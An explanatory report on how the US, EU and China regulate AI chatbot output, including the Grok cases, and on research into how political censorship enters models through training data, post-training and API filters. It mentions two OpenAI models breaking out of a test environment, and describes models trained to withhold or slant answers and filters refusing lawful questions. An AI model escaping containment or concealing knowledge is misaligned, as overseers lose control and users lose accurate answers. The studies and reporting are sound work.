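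These cases can change how models answer even if no court rules on the speech question. Before the October suits, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety in the states' earlier campaign against social media companies, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A developer facing a settlement that large has reason to make its model more cautious, including about lawful and useful answers on health or violence. A Chinese company can see the minimum scores in the national standard before it launches, while an American company learns what a court considers unsafe only after someone has been hurt, and may not learn it at all if the case settles.

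### What the government will buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, director of the White House's budget office, told agencies how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). A vendor's model must meet two principles:

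- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

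Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency may also ask about the instructions the model receives before each conversation, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, to see whether the model treats them alike.

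Unlike China's standard, Vought's memo sets no number of questions or pass mark. Each agency decides for itself whether the documents are good enough, which makes the requirement easier to meet but harder to predict. Agencies must write the relevant terms into new contracts so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order also lets them charge the vendor for removing the system, according to PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules.

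Agencies may also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Chinese content rules would clearly count, and on a literal reading, EU and US state laws would too.

The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. Models under a free, open-source licence are also exempt. Agencies are still supposed to check those models against the two principles before use, but a downloaded model may have no vendor to supply the paperwork. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

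### Neutrality or pressure on viewpoints?

The principles are worded neutrally, but the order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases to be kept out of federal systems, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). It names no conservative counterpart. Officials who decide what counts as ideological have one clear example of what the president dislikes, and a vendor can infer which way to slant its models. Developers also sell much the same models to agencies and the public, so a change made to win a contract could affect the answers everyone gets.

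In the order, the government replies that it should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but should not spend public money on models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. A company that disagrees can keep its model as it is and sell it to customers other than federal agencies. It can also disclose its choices, or give agencies a version with different instructions and leave the public version unchanged.

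A government can choose what it buys, and an agency has good reason to want accurate history from a research tool. But the Supreme Court has held that officials generally cannot cancel a contract to punish a contractor's political speech, or use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. An agency would therefore have a strong legal case for rejecting a chatbot that gave wrong dates, but a much weaker one for dropping a company because the public version of its chatbot defended diversity programmes.

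In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy for AI products sold to anyone, which weakened the argument that the policy concerns only federal purchases. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its model's output for ideological reasons it doesn't disclose could be deceiving its customers and breaking the law. Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

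Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that companies could avoid the prohibition by telling users repeatedly and conspicuously that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for. That makes the proposal closer to a disclosure rule than to a ban. An official would still have to decide which answers are distorted, and on contested questions people disagree about exactly that. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Whether that protects a chatbot's answers depends on the question that Judge Conway left open.

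The pressure is still much lighter than in China, where a company cannot legally offer its service to the public until it completes filing. A company that ignores the US order may lose a large customer.

### The companies' own rules

Companies write most of the rules on what American chatbots will produce. The government also starts from these rules when it buys a model, since the first item on Vought's list is the developer's acceptable use policy. This policy tells customers what they may not do with the service, and the company can suspend those who break it. Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should answer and guides its post-training. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

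Companies' usage policies can prohibit speech that the government could not. Suppose a volunteer asks a chatbot for a letter urging voters to support a candidate for the state legislature. A law against writing such a letter would be plainly unconstitutional, but OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic narrowed a similar blanket ban in September 2025 to uses that are deceptive, disrupt the democratic process or target particular voters. Under those versions, the volunteer could use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write an honest letter to the general public.

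The behaviour specifications are more alike. The February 2025 Model Spec allows general persuasive political content, but not content tailored to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. ChatGPT might therefore write the letter even though OpenAI's terms forbid the volunteer to use it in a campaign. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also permits persuasive writing. It does not treat an argument written at a user's request as Claude's own sincere claim, and it says Claude should be able to make the best case for most views. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues.

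If the volunteer then asked for a version that played on the fears of elderly voters in one district, the request would break both companies' rules against manipulation. Their rules differ on ordinary campaigning, where the law lets each company choose.

A published specification describes how the developer wants a model to behave. The model may not follow it, but outsiders can test whether it does. The Chinese standard is also public, but companies generally don't publish the question banks that determine what their models must refuse in practice. American companies, however, can rewrite their rules whenever they like, and a user who dislikes the change can do little except switch to another model.

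### Where federal pre-emption stands

AI companies want federal law to override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (University of Turku, *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*). As of late November 2026 Congress had not passed a statute that overrides state AI laws in general.

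The White House then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would bar states from regulating how companies develop models or holding developers liable when others misuse them. In its July proposal, the FTC argued that a state law requiring companies to alter truthful output is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

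The FTC's example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people. Colorado had already repealed it, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In May, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's suits against the original. Federal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's law.

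Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). His claim about the president is well supported, because an executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state law. The FTC's theory is harder to assess until a court rules on it. Federal regulations can sometimes override state law, but the commission has proposed only a policy statement.

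The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four other members of the House. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would mainly affect laws on the most capable models, such as California's and New York's.

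The bill would leave most of the content rules described above in place. It preserves laws that apply to businesses generally, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The eight states could therefore probably continue their consumer protection suits, and New York and California could keep their rules for companion chatbots. A court that read "developer" broadly might narrow those exceptions, since OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public.

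In November Trahan proposed protecting the states further through "floor preemption", under which federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. The proposal now has better prospects in the House because Democrats take control there in January 2027. But it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want, and someone would have to decide when a state's law is more protective than the federal one.

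## How European law treats illegal, misleading and risky output

Several EU laws apply to AI output, and one image or sentence can fall under more than one of them. There is no single list of answers that an AI system must not give. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a few kinds of system and requires labels on synthetic content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the platforms where much of that content spreads. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including false information. Hate speech and Holocaust denial are still mainly matters of national criminal law.

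The University of Turku comparison describes the EU's approach as based on its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects freedom of expression, but lawmakers may restrict that freedom to protect other people's rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. European legislators can therefore pass some limits on speech that American courts would strike down.

### Banned systems

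Two of the original eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to what a chatbot produces. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The other covers systems that distort behaviour, with the same actual or likely harm, by exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty. A companion chatbot built to talk lonely pensioners out of their savings would break these bans. A general chatbot that gave a pensioner bad investment advice probably would not, because a careless answer is not a manipulative technique.

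Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the deal that the European Parliament and the member states reached in May bars anyone from putting a system on the EU market to make such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The requirement for safety measures extends the ban from dedicated "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes, to general image generators. It also makes the ban milder than Minnesota's strict-liability law. Regulators and courts still have to decide which measures are reasonable.

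The AI Act does not cover private, non-professional use, so national law applies to a person who makes such an image at home. France punishes sexual deepfakes with up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors widen criminal investigation into X*.

### Labels on synthetic content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires fake content to be disclosed but does not forbid it. Suppose a campaign group uses a voice generator to make a recording in which a mayor seems to admit taking bribes, and posts it online. The company that makes the generator must put a machine-readable mark in the file showing that the recording is artificial, and the group must tell its audience the same. Labelling the recording does not make it lawful in other respects, and the mayor could still sue for defamation.

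The article also requires chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

China normally has the generating service add both the visible and the hidden label. In the EU, as Yicai explained in August, the system's maker must add the hidden label and whoever publishes a deepfake must add the visible one. An anonymous publisher can ignore the labelling rule more easily than a company with customers across Europe can, so the hidden label may prove more reliable. The fine for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code for marking and labelling content,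 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### AI output on large platforms

Under the DSA, other EU and national laws determine what content is illegal. Platforms must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and fail to act. Article 34 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

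Suppose a user of the social network X asks Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the woman in a photograph, and Grok posts the result as a reply. Anyone can report the post, and X has to deal with the report. Under Articles 34 and 35, X should also have considered beforehand that Grok might do this thousands of times. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. In one of them, X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

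Vergnolle argues that Grok belongs in these reports because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. This argument is persuasive for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, but less so for Grok's separate app and website, where users may never share the output.

### Holocaust denial and national criminal law

On 17 November 2025, Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass executions. More than a million people died at the camp. The post was still visible two days later and had a million views, according to JusticeInfo's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

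France made it a crime in 1990 to publicly dispute Nazi crimes against humanity. Germany has a similar law, and a 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish denial of the Holocaust at least when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects such statements.

Paris prosecutors added the post to an investigation of X that they had opened in January 2025. By the end of that week Grok was answering questions about Auschwitz accurately, as an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) noted, but correcting a model does not end a criminal case. Because a chatbot cannot be prosecuted, prosecutors have to show that a person or company was responsible. They are therefore seeking charges against X and its owner, Elon Musk, that include complicity in denying crimes against humanity, Newsday reports. Any trial would have to settle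 whether running a chatbot that produces a denial can amount to complicity.

### False statements about people

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand that errors be corrected or erased. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb used these rules to complain to Norway's data protection authority about ChatGPT. A Norwegian man had asked the chatbot about himself, and it described him as the convicted murderer of two of his sons. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

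The radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia lost because he could not prove that OpenAI was careless or that anyone believed the story. The man who filed this complaint did not have to prove either, because the right to accurate data does not require fault. A claim for damages is harder, since a company can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

The remedy is hard to apply to a language model because the model has no record about the man that an engineer could find and correct. A developer can train the model further or block answers that contain his name, but neither step would correct copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

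Platforms that publish false statements by others also have duties under the GDPR. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian advertising website where an anonymous user had posted an ad falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services. The court held that such websites share responsibility for sensitive personal data in users' posts. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that they cannot use the DSA's protection from liability to avoid their GDPR duties.

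### Grok, from complaint to injunction

European authorities have used most of these laws against Grok:

| Authority | Law | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | GDPR and Dutch civil law | Sexual images of people without consent, and of children | Injunction on 26 March 2026 |
| European Commission | DSA | How X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | Opened on 26 January 2026, undecided on 3 December |
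| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Use of personal data in Grok's images | Opened in February 2026 |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Holocaust denial, sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images | Sought charges in May 2026 |

The Dutch case was the quickest. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit posted images with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over the next eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced a block on edits that undress real people on 14 January.

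Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, did not think these steps were enough. On 4 February it sent xAI and X a formal demand to stop, and after getting no reply it went to court. The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, "categorically" rejecting any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images, and repeated this on 9 March after meeting Offlimits. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

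Largely because of the video, the Amsterdam District Court found reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked (*Interim Judgement*, 2026). It also noted that the companies had contradicted themselves by claiming both that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material and that no one could fully guarantee this. The companies had rerun the foundation's prompts and reported that Grok refused them on X, but they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law prohibits making such images.

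The court needed two legal grounds. An undressed image of a real person breaches the GDPR because it uses that person's data, but an image of an invented child may contain nobody's data. For child sexual abuse material, the court therefore relied on the general Dutch rule against unlawful conduct. The companies argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that, whether or not xAI is also liable for unlawful images, it is the right party to prevent them because it controls what Grok can do.

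The injunction bars xAI from generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok still produces this material. Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. Jahangir calls it the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content.

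The ruling is interim, so the judge only had to find the claims plausible, and a full trial could end differently. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Those images do not show that xAI broke the Dutch order, which protects people living in the Netherlands.

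Offlimits got its injunction 50 days after its first letter, while the Commission has not reached a decision after more than ten months. The Commission's task is harder because it has to assess X's management of risks across the EU, and a fine would have to survive an appeal. Vergnolle nevertheless sees the case as a test of whether the EU needs more AI law or better enforcement, since child sexual abuse material was already illegal when Grok produced it.

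### Which AI Act duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. But the rules that matter most for chatbot output already apply.

| AI Act rule | Applies from | Change made by the Omnibus |
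|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No delay |
| Telling people they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 | Four more months |
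| Bans on systems for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 | Delayed from August 2027 |

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, but they were still being negotiated when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

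The Act treats dangerous capabilities differently from deepfakes. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A code of practice describes one way to do this. No article specifically bans a model from giving usable instructions for making a biological weapon.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, order changes, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines for model makers go up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the office sent model makers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models may pose large-scale risks, according to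 Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office also enforces Articles 5 and 50 against chatbots whose makers trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and against AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. If a bank builds its own chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority is responsible. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025.

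These powers are broader than the CAC's in one respect, because the AI Office can examine a model that its maker offers only through other companies' products. But it doesn't approve models before launch, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That month, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who co-led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

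### Do vague duties suppress lawful speech?

Critics argue that companies will remove lawful content when they are unsure what the law requires. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves a harmful post online, but may only annoy the author if it removes a lawful one. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made this case against the DSA in 2025.

The argument is strongest where the DSA also covers legal content. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the Commission's preliminary finding, in November 2026, that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of its feed showing users one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Such videos are generally legal, and the finding concerns how TikTok recommends them. It does not order TikTok to delete any, but a cautious company might still show fewer videos about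 depression, including helpful ones.

The Dutch injunction could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. It allows undressed images of people who have expressly consented, but Grok had no way to check consent, so the safest course for xAI would be to block all such edits. Few people would miss them, but users could lose much more under a rule about disputed history or politics.

Defenders reply that the limits protect other people's rights and that companies can challenge them in court. The DSA also requires large platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression and lets users contest the removal of their posts. X has repeatedly gone to court. In October 2026 it lost a challenge in Ireland's High Court to the media regulator's handling of users' complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

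X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul a €120 million DSA fine from December 2025, and the US Justice Department has applied to support X. Regulators objected that X's blue checkmarks could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The case is therefore weak evidence that the EU punishes opinions, but it shows that a company can contest a penalty before independent judges.

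Other critics think the rules remove too little. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found links to deepfake pornography for 46 women, about one in six of the female MEPs, and four men. They found sexualised images of eight of the women. Most of the other cases involved pages that offered tools to make such images, or search results left over from removed pages. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, whereas American law gives platforms 48 hours. The DSA's strongest duties also do not apply to the small, often offshore websites that host most of this material.

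Court review works best when there is a decision to challenge, such as a fine or a deleted post. It helps users much less when a chatbot becomes more cautious. If a developer trains its model to avoid questions about immigration for fear of a European regulator, users have no removed post to appeal over under the DSA. The developer does not have to explain the refusal, and users may not know that the model once answered such questions.

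## How political restrictions get into a model and which ones stay in downloaded weights

Downloaded weights include the political restrictions created in pre-training and post-training, but not those added by service-side filters. Pre-training mostly slants a model's answers, while post-training can also make it withhold them.

### State media in the training data

Developers take much of their pre-training text from the web, where Chinese state media articles are free to read and other sites copy them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how such text affects models. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

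The first study looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with the state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still keep most of them.

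Counting by website therefore gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media sites supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in another open collection. The share is much higher in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, where state media supplied 17.8 percent of the pages. More than half of those came from outlets under government editorial control.

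OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised state-coordinated text. They gave five models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of such text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

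The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

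The next two studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language had produced them. On questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. When AI models judged the pairs, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent with Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent with Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

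The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, four American models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the answers in the local language were less favourable.

These American models absorbed the slant without instructions from a Chinese regulator. But the evidence is weaker for commercial models than for Llama, because nobody outside the companies can retrain Claude or GPT-4o without state media and compare the results. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and that the comparison of countries shows only a correlation. The Llama experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the model was trained on the scripted news last, and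 later examples probably change the weights more than earlier ones. The main tests used models that are now old, although the researchers repeated three of the studies with the newest models available at publication.

The findings also contain no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in a Fortune report on the research.

Research on Western political issues also suggests that pre-training matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three models with public training data. Across eight issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most of the models already showed these positions before post-training.

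State media on the open web probably doesn't explain all of the difference between Chinese and American models. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99 percent of the prompts. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text, but it also controlled R1's post-training.

### How post-training teaches a model to withhold answers

A developer that wants its model to avoid questions about Taiwan's independence can pair such questions with a stock answer and train the model on the pairs. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the stock answer more likely. The developer can also have the model write several answers, score them, and adjust the weights to favour those that score high. After enough examples, the model gives the stock answer even to questions the developer never wrote.

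A model can learn to withhold answers from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems and added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model withheld a proper answer to 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, the figure was 82 percent, and with ten copies of a single refusal sentence, attached to different questions, it was 98.5 percent. The model's scores on three tests of mathematics and science barely fell. Alibaba may already have given the Qwen model some political restrictions, which could have made this behavior easier to learn.

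The restriction also spread to other Chinese political topics that were not in the added examples. Something similar may happen in commercial models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes asking Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order. The answer soon turned to "the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The author suspects that training for China's pre-launch tests teaches models to react to topics such as human rights, regardless of which country the question is about. But the questions went through OpenRouter, so a hosting company's instructions could also have influenced the answers.

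Post-training can also replace refusals with slanted answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested several generations of Alibaba's models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for agreement with the Party's positions. Qwen3-8B had already come close to that score when it did answer. The change fits the incentive in China's tests, which limit how often a model may refuse permitted questions. But 16 questions is a small sample, and Alibaba may also have changed the pre-training data.

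### Whether a restricted model still holds the facts

If a developer had removed all accounts of the Tiananmen killings from the pre-training data, later training on unrelated subjects could not teach the model about them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to study two Qwen3 models. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and listed the facts a good answer might contain.

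Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model originally produced 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, it produced 73 percent. The extra facts must have been in the weights already. Both models could also identify many of their own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's work. The test included only questions that a Qwen3 model sometimes answered correctly, so the result may not hold for subjects that a model always refuses to discuss. The remaining 27 percent of the facts could be missing from the weights, or the restriction could still be preventing the model from stating them.

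R1's written reasoning sometimes reveals information that its answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that in 11.1 percent of valid responses, the reasoning contained keywords on the topic and the final answer contained none. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that when a version of R1 refused, it nearly always cut its reasoning short, leaving almost none to read. But when the researchers forced it to stop reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 requests, so the missing reasoning is more a sign of refusal than a cause of it.

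Frank found that a simple classifier could identify sensitive Chinese topics from the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question, even when those topics were left out of the classifier's training. This worked about as well for a Microsoft model as for Chinese ones, so recognising a topic does not by itself make a model withhold an answer. Frank argues that post-training links this recognition to a particular response. For example, one of Z.ai's models answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

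*How Alignment Routes* (2026) traced such a link in Qwen3-8B. A signal for political content forms partway through the network, and a few later components push the output towards refusal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions in Qwen3 and another in DeepSeek-R1.

Frank also suppressed the political signal in four models to see whether they would answer more accurately. In three of them, including the Microsoft model, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. This is weak evidence that the restriction had been hiding facts, partly because the models had already answered many of the questions accurately. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but named the wrong event in 39 percent of its answers, in one case replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Its facts and its restriction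 seem to depend on the same signal. This is compatible with the results of Casademunt and colleagues, who tested other Qwen3 models, because retraining may recover facts that a cruder edit destroys.

### The same model with and without the service's filter

Kimi K2.6's refusals in one test came from a filter on Moonshot's API, not from the model's weights. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models with questions about extracts from companies' annual reports, on matters such as revenue. Moonshot's own API refused 20 of the questions as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when identical requests were sent through another company's service, which passed them to the same Moonshot system.

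Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Two concerned the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six concerned Nintendo and seem to have been refused by mistake. DeepSeek's API also blocked questions about Kweichow Moutai. Such blocks were rare, but an analyst who needed Moutai's figures could not get them from DeepSeek's own service.

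A filter can also reject a long document because of one paragraph. For *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers put up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs into a single prompt, and Moonshot's service rejected most of the longest prompts to Kimi K3. By removing paragraphs step by step, the researchers traced the rejections to three: one on Taiwanese frigates, one on Luo Longji, an intellectual purged under Mao, and one on the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng. Z.ai's service also rejected the paragraph about Cheng. That paragraph mentions both his detention and prostitution, and the researchers could not tell which had triggered Z.ai's filter.

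*SeekerGym* (2026) reports that the filter on Alibaba's cloud service blocked Qwen3-235B at every step of a task involving articles on the former leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Neither a speech by Xi nor encyclopedia entries on Party leaders is obviously criticism of China, so these filters may be reacting to names, which would fit the keyword lists that the Chinese standard requires.

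DeepSeek-R1 is different because many of its restrictions are in the weights. In the audit described earlier, DeepSeek's API rarely blocked a political topic outright. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 also withholds answers when it runs locally. They asked R1 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and on 66 of those topics it did not answer any question properly. The two tests used different questions and definitions, so comparing them does not show exactly what share of the restrictions comes from the weights.

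R1 surprised people partly because some earlier models had behaved differently. In an informal test, Interconnected's *was zuck right about chinese ai models* found that downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5 answered questions about 1989 and Xi, while cloud versions were more restricted. Axios's *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025) also found the China-hosted version of DeepSeek less likely to give answers that might offend Beijing. Downloading a model removes the hosted service's filters, including any against misuse, but how much political restriction remains depends on the model.

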